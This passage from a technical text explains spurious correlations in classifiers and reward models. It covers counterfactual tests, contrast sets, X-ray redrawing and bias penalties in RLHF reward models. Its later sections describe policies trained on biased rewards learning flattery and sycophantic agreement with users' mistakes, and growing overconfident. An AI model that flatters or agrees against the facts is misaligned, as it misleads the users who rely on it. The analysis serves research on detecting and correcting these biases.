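Many methods infer the groups from a first model's mistakes. If that model relies on a shortcut, its errors should contain many cases in which the shortcut fails. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for a simple case. Let Z match Y in a share ρ of cases, and let the model's output equal Z except with probability ε, whether or not Z matches Y. Then

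```
share of mismatched cases among the errors
    =  (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / ( ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) )
```

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, mismatched cases make up 72% of the errors but 5% of the data. At ε = 0.3, when the model follows the shortcut less closely, their share of the errors falls to 11%. The share is 47% for the bird classifier at the start of this section, which has a 90% match rate. More than half of its inferred "minority" would therefore be ordinary hard cases.

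Inference is harder when there are several spurious attributes. Suppose the background predicts the label in 90% of photos and a watermark does so in 80%, and the two are independent within each class. Splitting the data by whether the background matches the label leaves the watermark equally predictive in both groups, so invariance training treats it as a stable feature. Chen and colleagues prove that splitting data into majority and minority groups can fail in this way. They propose grouping cases by a shortcut model's predictions so that those predictions are independent of the label within each group, and then balancing the labels.

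Every method here must make assumptions, because the data do not show which predictive feature is the spurious one. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) avoids committing to one set of groups by training several last-layer classifiers, penalizing them for resembling each other, and averaging their predictions. On nine datasets, this often beat earlier methods without group labels. It still relies on some of the classifiers finding the useful features.

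Methods that claim to train without group labels often still use them to tune their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues observed that virtually all methods in the field did this.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, studied settings where data are scarce and the validation set has the same strong spurious correlation as the training set. There were too few minority cases to choose settings reliably. They also tried to infer groups by clustering heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, but this worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. Methods that used such explanations to correct a model generally did better than group DRO and DFR. However, they applied group DRO to an already biased network, whereas it is normally used from the start of training.

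It is therefore usually worth paying people to label Z in at least a sample of the test data. The labels must be accurate, because errors shrink the measured gap. If labellers recorded the wrong background for a random 10% of the bird photos, half of the apparently mismatched photos would actually match, and the measured gap would be about 0.17 instead of 0.35.

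## Testing a predictor with counterfactual inputs

Ordinary test data can show that a predictor depends on a spurious attribute Z only if Z varies in those data. A more direct test is to change Z in one case, hold everything else fixed, and compare the two predictions. This works even for values of Z that never occur in the data, but the result is unreliable if the input is altered poorly.

### Switching Z in the three-variable model

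In the lung model, exposure X1 causes severity Y, which causes the test reading X2. Suppose a setting Z on the test instrument also affects the reading:

```
X1 := N1
Y  := X1 + NY
X2 := Y + 2Z + N2
```

If Z is 0 throughout training, the fitted predictors are the same as before. When X1 and NY have variance 10, least squares gives weights of 1/11 on X1 and 10/11 on X2. For a patient with X1 = 2, Y = 3 and X2 = 3.5, switching Z to 1 while keeping the patient's noise terms fixed leaves X1 and Y unchanged but raises X2 to 5.5.

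| Predictor | Prediction at Z = 0 | Prediction at Z = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X1 and X2 | 3.36 | 5.18 | 1.82 |
| Uses X1 only | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first predictor moves by 10/11 × 2, or 1.82, for every patient, although nobody's severity has changed.

The test measures dependence on Z, but that isn't enough to decide which predictor to use. If every patient had Z = 1, the first predictor's squared error would rise from 0.91 to 4.21, still well below the causal predictor's 10.

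Changing individual cases can also reveal dependence that doesn't show up in overall rates. In the earlier helpfulness example, the reviewers' ages masked the effect of sentiment.

### How altered inputs differ from true counterfactuals

We could compute the altered reading exactly because we knew every equation. With real text and images, someone has to make the altered input, and it may not match the true counterfactual.

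A true counterfactual often differs from an edited input because it includes the changes to everything downstream of Z. Suppose a nurse writes down the test reading X2, which gives a third input X3 := X2 + N3, and a predictor averages X2 and X3. Switching Z to 1 raises both inputs by 2, so the prediction rises by 2. A tester who raises only X2 by 2 would see the prediction rise by 1.

| Method | Example | How the result can depart from a true counterfactual |
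|---|---|---|
| Word swaps and templates | Replace one actor's name with another's | Other effects of Z stay as they were, and the text may stop making sense |
| Human edits | Rewrite a review to reverse its sentiment | Editors choose which effects to change and often repeat a few patterns |
| Language-model rewrites | Remove negation from a sentence but keep its meaning | The rewrite may also change the tone, length or difficulty |
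| Image generators built on an SCM | Redraw an X-ray as if the patient had been lying down | Effects follow the graph, which may be wrong, and the generator may alter other things |

Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a film review leaves the original plot and jokes in place. If the prediction doesn't change, the classifier may still be using genre, which it can infer from the plot. If the prediction does change, the classifier may be reacting to the unnatural text rather than to genre. A narrow edit suits a narrow question, such as whether a classifier responds to one name or to one marker on an X-ray.

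### Edits that should change the answer

The edits described so far should not change the prediction. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts also make small edits that change the correct answer. One of their examples is a true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one of a pair of photographs. Changing "two" to "three" or the dogs to cats makes the statement false. A contrast set is a group of such variations on one test case.

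A small edit that changes the correct answer leaves most surface features in place, including any cue that a shortcut uses. A predictor that relies on the cue will tend to repeat its old answer, which is now wrong. Adversarial examples instead change a model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. Gardner and colleagues also advise editors not to look at any model's outputs while they work, so that the set doesn't merely reflect one model's weaknesses.

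"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" introduced contrast sets for ten language datasets and found that performance on them was up to 25% lower than on the original test sets. For many of the datasets, one person could write roughly 1,000 cases in about a week. The paper also reports consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers every case correctly. This is much stricter than accuracy. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of four cases correctly would get all four right only 66% of the time.

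A failure on a contrast set shows that the model has the wrong decision rule near that case, but success doesn't show that the rule is right, because the editors can't try every possible change.

An analyst needs both edits that should change the answer and edits that should leave it the same. A predictor that always gives the same output passes every test of the second kind but fails the first. A predictor that reacts to any edit has the opposite problem.

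### Running the test

1. **Choose candidate attributes.** They can come from a causal graph, from people who know how the data arose, or from a search for cues that predict the label. The test gives no information about attributes that nobody tries.
2. **Generate pairs.** Each pair contains an original input and an altered version.
3. **Verify the pairs.** A checker should confirm that Z has changed and that the correct answer has stayed the same, or has changed as intended. It helps if the checker doesn't know which answer the editor wanted.
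4. **Measure the paired change.** For each pair, subtract the original prediction from the altered one. It is also worth recording how often the final decision changes.
5. **Test its significance.** With n independent pairs, an average change d̄ and a standard deviation s of the changes, the usual statistic is

```
t = d̄ / (s / √n)
```

6. **Interpret the result.** Compare it with the effect of control edits that alter the input to a similar extent but leave Z alone.

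Pairing each altered input with its original removes the variation between cases from the comparison. Suppose a classifier's probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across cases, but the changes within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average change is 1 point. Comparing 100 altered inputs with 100 unrelated originals would give a standard error of about 4.2 points.

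An average can hide changes in opposite directions. If an edit raises half of the predicted probabilities by 20 percentage points and lowers the other half by 20, the average change is zero. The share of changed decisions or the average absolute change may reveal these changes. But even a harmless edit will change some predictions, so these measures particularly need a control.

### UNMASK on language inference

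In language inference, the task MNLI is designed to test, the first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Two well-known shortcuts are to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a negation and "entailment" when the sentences share many words. Such cues arise from how people write the examples. Gardner and colleagues cite a finding that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples in SNLI, another dataset for this task.

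A trained classifier does not necessarily use every cue in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both the search for cues and the test of whether a classifier depends on them.

1. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as an executable predicate, a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description.
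2. The program runs every predicate on the data and keeps those associated with a label. The association must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, and appear again in held-out data.
3. A screening test looks at cases where the cue is present but its associated label is wrong. The cue stays in the running if the classifier predicts that label more often in these cases than when the cue is absent.
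4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences. The predicate confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the relation without seeing the intended label. If a rewrite fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again.
5. A paired t-test compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. The cue counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

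An odds ratio compares the odds of a label with and without the cue. About 53% of the MNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are contradictions, which gives odds of 1.13. The share is about 28% among the other pairs, which gives odds of 0.39 and an odds ratio of about 2.9.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MNLI pairs, and the statistical screening selected ten. Ravuru and Srivastava tested these ten on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model with more pretraining. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

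| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Change | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
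| A word such as "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
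| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Neither model met the criteria for using the cue with the highest odds ratio. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it.

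That is right in principle, but this cue is poor evidence for it. The average change was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the cues that BERT did use. The test had only 27 pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimated its power at 0.34, so it would probably have missed an effect of this size. At their threshold of 0.01, the power was only about 0.15, and reaching 0.8 would take about 120 pairs.

The evidence is more convincing for the three cues that only BERT used, because RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on the same edited sentences. If the edits had often changed the correct answer, the predictions of RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have changed too.

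### How good were the edits?

In one edit that Ravuru and Srivastava published, the original premise is about temples in Nepal, and the original hypothesis rules out pagodas for both Hindus and Buddhists there "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o removed two instances of "all" from the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to say that the temples cannot use the pagoda form because the style is unknown. The edited sentences still contradict each other, and the predicates no longer detect four cues that were in the original pair.

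But the edited hypothesis still contains a negation, "cannot", which isn't on the predicate's list of words such as "no", "not" and "can't". A classifier that responds to negation in general would still respond to it, so testing with this edit could underestimate the classifier's reliance on the cue.

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The edits preserved the correct label in 45 of the 50 MNLI cases and 49 of the 50 comments, or 94% overall. The five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as one that replaced "never" with "rarely". The edits removed the intended cue in 98 of the 100 cases.

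Even a few bad edits matter when the effects are this small. If 10% of the edits changed the correct answer, the probability a perfect classifier gives to the original answer could fall by 10 percentage points on average, which is more than several of the changes in the table. Reducing word overlap also requires paraphrasing, which may make an entailment harder to recognise even for a classifier that does not use word overlap. A control edit that paraphrased as much but kept the overlap high would help separate the effect of paraphrasing from the effect of lower overlap.

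### Cues that belong to the task

In two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, the statistical screening found cues such as "terrible" and "excellent". Five of the ten cues in SST-2 and eight of the ten in IMDB appeared often enough to test, and BERT counted as using none of them. The average changes were only 0.26 and 0.67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because sentiment words express what the classifier should predict.

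Despite this result, BERT may still use words like "terrible". If an edit removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative, the review has to express the sentiment in some other way, so a classifier that only counts negative words could also pass. The sentiment tests also covered only one training run of one model.

On CivilComments, both models used all ten cues. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points in one run. Insults are a reasonable sign of toxicity, so a large response to them isn't necessarily a fault. After an edit shows that a classifier uses a cue, the analyst still has to decide whether it should.

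### Using the cues to retrain

The predicates can also label training data automatically, so methods that need group labels can be used without people recording Z. Ravuru and Srivastava used the resulting groups for last-layer retraining on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% with human labels.

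On language inference, the best results came from a product of experts. This method trains the classifier together with a simple model that receives only the cues, to discourage the classifier from learning them. With extra weight on rare combinations of cue and label, the method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test set for word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa's accuracy rose less, from 74.5% to 78.6%.

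The causal test itself contributed little to these gains. On CivilComments, excluding the one cue that failed a stricter version of the test raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, but results varied by more than that between training runs.

A classifier that responds less to the edits isn't necessarily better. Retraining only BERT's last layer reduced its average response to the edits by 62%, but its worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell from 62.1% to 37.9%.

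Ravuru and Srivastava list three main limits. The method can't find topics, styles or other attributes that a simple predicate doesn't capture. Edits can't hold every other property of a text fixed. When several cues occur in the same example, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured change reflects their combined effect.

### Redrawing chest X-rays

Some attributes of an image affect almost every pixel, so swapping a small patch isn't enough to change them. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built RadCF, a generator that redraws an X-ray under different conditions. In its SCM, the image has four recorded causes: the patient's age, the patient's sex, the view, and whether there is an effusion (fluid around the lungs). The view depends on how the patient is positioned, and less mobile patients are more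 often X-rayed lying down.

RadCF follows the three-step procedure for counterfactuals. It runs the generator backwards to infer the noise that produced an image, changes one of the causes, and runs the generator forwards with the same noise.

To test whether this can expose a shortcut, Xing and colleagues trained effusion classifiers on ten datasets with increasingly strong correlations between view and effusion. In the first dataset, 18% of standing patients and 10% of those lying down had an effusion. In the last, the figures were 81% and 0.6%.

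Redrawing the test images from the other view changed 11% of the predictions when the association was weakest and 47% when it was strongest. On the real images, all ten classifiers had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Ordinary testing revealed much less of the problem because the test images contained the same association as the training images. As a control, the researchers flipped, shifted and recoloured the images without changing the view, and the effect of these edits did not grow as the association got stronger.

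The 47% is an imperfect measure of reliance on the view. A separate classifier judged that RadCF had changed the view successfully in 99.6% of cases but had preserved the effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches must be that classifier's mistakes. In other cases, RadCF may really have added or removed signs of an effusion, and then the prediction should change. Such changes can't easily explain the rise from 11% to 47%, because the same generator made all the altered images. Differences between classifiers are therefore more trustworthy here than any single figure.

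The SCM also requires the inferred noise to be independent of the recorded causes. In one version of the generator, a simple classifier could still predict the original view from the inferred noise, with an AUC of 0.967. Hidden common causes are another risk, and images and labels alone cannot rule them out.

An SCM makes it possible to trace the downstream effects of a change. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues added an arrow from effusion to view, because an effusion can make it harder for a patient to stand. Changing the effusion status then also changed the view in 307 of 1,500 cases. An edit that kept the view fixed would omit this effect.

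Adding redrawn images to the training data greatly reduced the classifier's reliance on the shortcut. At the strongest association, changing the view altered 59.3% of predictions from a classifier trained without redrawn images, but only 11.5% from one trained with them. The AUC on real images hardly changed. The researchers used different versions of the generator for training and testing, so that a classifier couldn't do well just by learning the artifacts of the training version.

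### Edits that add something else

Generators without an explicit causal model can add attributes that nobody requested. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used text prompts to add diseases to normal chest X-rays. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of the resulting images realistic. For the six findings the researchers kept, the requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of images. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of images for most other prompts, and in 92% for the prompt to add fluid in the lungs.

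Cooke and colleagues then tested four X-ray models and found that adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. They interpret this as shortcut learning, and some of it probably is. But a model may be right to predict an enlarged heart after an edit meant to add only a lung mass, because the edit may also have enlarged the heart. The researchers also warn that the edits may contain changes too subtle for a person to see.

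*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) constructs altered images from the evidence that the classifier uses, without a separate generator. This avoids confusing a generator's behavior with the classifier's. However, the method searches for a nearby image that the classifier puts in another class, so it doesn't show what would happen if a chosen attribute changed.

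### Training on edited text

Counterfactually augmented data is used for training rather than testing. People make small edits to an example that reverse its label, and the classifier trains on both versions. A cue that is the same in both can't help the classifier tell them apart, which should discourage shortcuts.

Genuine features also become useless if nobody edits them. Joshi and He (2021) showed this with a linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. For example, suppose an input has two genuine features and one spurious one. Each averages +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative cases, with independent noise of variance 1. Least squares gives all three equal weight. If editors reverse the label by changing only the first genuine feature, the other two no longer predict the label in the combined original and edited data, and their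 weights fall to zero.

| Training data | Accuracy, spurious feature as in training | Accuracy, spurious feature uninformative | Accuracy, spurious feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Edits to one genuine feature | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Edits to both genuine features | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Incomplete edits help if the spurious association reverses, but they do harm if it merely disappears.

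In real text, an editor might turn an entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained on many such edits learns to compare verbs, and may then miss a change from "two children" to "three children". Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples, half of them edited by inserting words. It scored 79.3% on new insertions, while a model trained on the same amount of unedited data scored 74.9%. On edits that changed a negation, the scores were 55.0% and 69.3%, respectively. Using more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI for the same amount of data.

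The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut, predicting contradiction from negation, because editors often made contradictions by adding a negation. Training with the edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on MNLI pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding counterfactually edited examples to the training data had no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data. It concluded that such edits are still valuable for testing, where experts can aim them at particular weaknesses.

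Later work has tried to vary the edits more or to change how models learn from them. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model rewrote film reviews more freely, and training on these rewrites beat training on minimal human edits in most tests on new kinds of text. *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) calls the neglect of unedited features myopia and adds training constraints across the dataset and within each pair to counter it.

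*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the standard classification loss. An original and its edited version have opposite labels but share all their unedited features. If the classifier starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, the two examples' updates to the weight on an unedited feature cancel, so only the edited features gain weight.

Their remedy adds a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal representations more alike for examples with the same label and less alike for examples with different labels. The loss compares each example with its edited version and with unrelated examples. The unrelated examples differ in many other features, which encourages the model to use those features too. Across four language models, this gave the best results on three of four unfamiliar test sets for both sentiment and language inference, although some gains were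 small.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2026) uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the spurious attribute. It uses a small set of these pairs to correct the model during training whenever its predictions violate the required invariance. This method doesn't require editing every genuine feature, but someone still has to know which spurious attribute to change.

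## Tests on reward models and language models

A shortcut in a reward model causes wrong predictions, as it does in a classifier, but it also passes to the model trained on the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. A language model, called the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is trained on observational data, it can learn to give higher scores for cues such as length or flattery, and the policy then learns to include those cues in its responses.

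Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. Here x is a prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, r is the reward, and σ turns any number into a probability:

```
P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )
```

Policy training usually limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, π_ref. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard result that the best policy is then

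```
π(y | x)  ∝  π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )
```

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's responses open with flattery, and the reward model gives flattery one extra point, whatever else the response contains. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or 7.4, so its share rises to 45%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 86%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts in which the user states a misconception, using 64 sampled responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

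### The causal graph of a preference judgement

A rough graph of how people come to prefer a response might look like this:

```
care taken in writing     → quality, length, format
the facts                 → quality, user's stated view
user's stated view        → agreement with the user
demographic cue in prompt → tone, advice
quality, length, format, agreement, tone, advice → preference
```

An answer's length would predict annotators' preferences even if they paid no attention to it, because careful writers tend to produce answers that are both better and longer. Agreement with the user would also predict preference, because users are often right. Both associations are confounded, and they can weaken once a policy learns to write longer answers without taking more care, or to agree with users regardless of the facts.

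The direct arrows from length and agreement to preference are a different problem. If hurried annotators treat length as a sign of quality, then length is a real cause of the label. It may be one in every dataset they produce, so comparing environments would not expose the problem. The analyst has to decide that this arrow is unwanted and say how much of length's effect comes from the useful detail that extra words can add.

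The training data contain associations that a reward model could use. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two responses used list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

### Rewriting twice

Comparing a reward model's average rewards for long and short responses mixes the effect of length with the effects of other features that vary with length. Asking a language model to rewrite each response at a different length is better, but the rewrite may also fix typos or change the tone.

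Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The rewriter first reverses W and then restores it, and the analyst compares the two rewrites, leaving out the original:

```
if W = 1:  δ = r(second rewrite, W = 1) − r(first rewrite, W = 0)
if W = 0:  δ = r(first rewrite, W = 1) − r(second rewrite, W = 0)

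estimated effect = average of δ over all responses
```

In one test, the researchers measured how starting a film review with a vowel affects the reward. The effect should be close to zero. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, and one of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is 0. As the researchers added more typos across the dataset, this estimate stayed near zero, while the other two methods became increasingly biased.

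The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the accidental changes have the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effects of everything else. Suppose that lengthening a response adds confident phrasing worth 0.5 points, while shortening it adds none. The estimated effect of length will then be 0.5 points too high, even after rewriting twice.

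Some evidence suggests that it matters whether a rewrite adds or removes an attribute. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model graded rewrites from 1 to 10. Direct rewrites averaged 9.38 when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one. When the rewriter was guided by evidence about the attribute, the scores were 9.60 and 9.32, respectively. Analysts who use double rewrites should therefore read samples in both directions.

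Reber and colleagues found that length, complexity and helpfulness affected the scores of several leading reward models much less than simple comparisons suggested, while sentiment affected them more. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. One reward model designed to reduce length bias improved less than it first appeared to, and may have started to penalise complexity. Their procedure costs about $60 for 25,000 film reviews. But it measures only the reward model, and a small effect on reward can still produce a large change in the policy, as in the flattery example.

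### Comparing the effect with human preferences

An attribute's effect on reward is not necessarily a mistake, because people may like the attribute too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to create pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness. For each attribute, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs.

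Averaged over attributes and models, the model's preferred response differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed from people's more than half the time. They did best on list formatting, which people also liked. On average, the presence of an attribute correlated at +0.36 with one strong reward model's preferences, but at −0.12 with people's.

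Reward models chose flattering agreement about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), whereas general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it in about 75–85% of cases. Despite the similar overall rate, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs.

### Penalising dependence on a cue

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the independence penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. They divide responses into bins by the spurious attribute, such as length, and add the maximum mean discrepancy between the bins to the training loss. They test a marginal version and a conditional one, which treats chosen and rejected responses separately.

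To test for sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained policies with each reward model, sampled 50 responses to each test prompt, and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
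| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The causal graph explains why the conditional penalty did better, although Wang and colleagues had derived the marginal one. The researchers added the phrase after they knew which response was chosen, so the label causes the cue in this dataset. This makes the task anti-causal, and the conditional penalty is the appropriate one for anti-causal tasks.

The table exaggerates the improvement, because a single response without the phrase is enough to change a prompt's result. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the phrase, the figures would mean that it appeared in 99.8% of responses with the ordinary reward model and 96.8% with the conditional penalty. The test also measures use of the phrase more than sycophancy, because the user's suggested answer was always correct and agreeing with it was right.

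In the other experiments, neither penalty was consistently better. For film reviews that mention music, the conditional penalty lowered the policy's accuracy at classifying sentiment from 74.0% to 55.7%, while the marginal penalty raised it to 88.4%. For shoe reviews that mention size, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 54.1% to 85.9%, and the marginal penalty had almost no effect. On length, policies trained with either penalty won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher.

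When applied to length, the marginal penalty also has the main limitation that Veitch and colleagues identified. If careful writing makes answers both longer and better, the penalty applies even to a reward model that measures quality perfectly.

### Separating causal factors without naming the cue

A penalty works only for cues that someone has thought of. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose CausalRM, which needs no list of cues. It splits the model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Training has four elements:

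- The reward depends only on the causal part, which must predict human preferences.
- An information bottleneck limits how much the causal part contains.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together.
- An adversary tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to prevent this.

In their sycophancy test, Yang and colleagues added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. In the test set, they added it to 30% of the chosen and 30% of the rejected responses. The table shows the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher.

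| Reward model | Accuracy | Change from training without the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| GoalRM (contrastive training) | 62.2% | −8.9 points |
| InfoRM (information bottleneck) | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

When chosen responses to mathematics problems were grouped by length, CausalRM's average rewards for the groups had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models gave longer answers noticeably lower scores. Policies trained with CausalRM correctly answered 74.0% of problems of familiar types, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for GoalRM.

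These results are good, but the causal explanation for them is weak. The prefix predicts preferences in the training data, so the first element trains the causal part to keep it, and the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part. Nothing in the objective distinguishes the prefix from quality, since both predict preferences. The bottleneck probably explains part of the robustness, since InfoRM also has one and came second. The prefix is also a stock phrase that expresses no agreement with any opinion, so the test is weak evidence about whether CausalRM would resist a user's mistaken belief.

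### Retraining and editing reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on response pairs in which GPT-4o had added an unwanted attribute to the rejected response, with the chosen response still labeled as preferred. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattering agreement. The models had not been overvaluing those last two attributes, so training against them overcorrected.

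*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also edits attributes that should matter, using a language model to improve one attribute while leaving the rest of the response unchanged. This guards against the reward model learning to score any edited response lower.

Other methods change a trained reward model directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds a direction in the model's internal representation that separates agreement with the user's suggested answer from disagreement, and removes that direction. The table shows how often reward models that had preferred the right answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it.

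| Reward model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B, BigBench | 30.5% | 17.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% | 88.7% |

The same edit to the same model improved results on general knowledge (MMLU) but worsened them on school mathematics (GSM8K), so the direction evidently represents more than sycophancy. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead selects which attributes to correct for each new dataset and edits only the reward model's final linear layer.

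Better instructions to the annotator may not remove the bias either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had a language model use Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, to choose between responses. A reward model built from readable criteria still learned a positive weight for sycophancy from those choices. With such a model, the analyst can see the weight and require it to be zero or negative.

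### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a successful correction can make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had caused neither change. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the damage.

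A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a response's length and confidence each have variance 1 under the starting policy and a correlation of −0.5, because hedging takes words. The reward is length plus confidence, both are normally distributed, and β = 1. The change in each average is then its own reward weight plus −0.5 times the other's:

| | Change in length | Change in confidence |
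|---|---|---|
| Reward both | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Remove length from the reward | −0.5 | +1 |

The reward for confidence is the same in both rows, but its effect doubles because rewarding length had been holding it back.

Sycophancy may have a similar link to length. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour endorsement.

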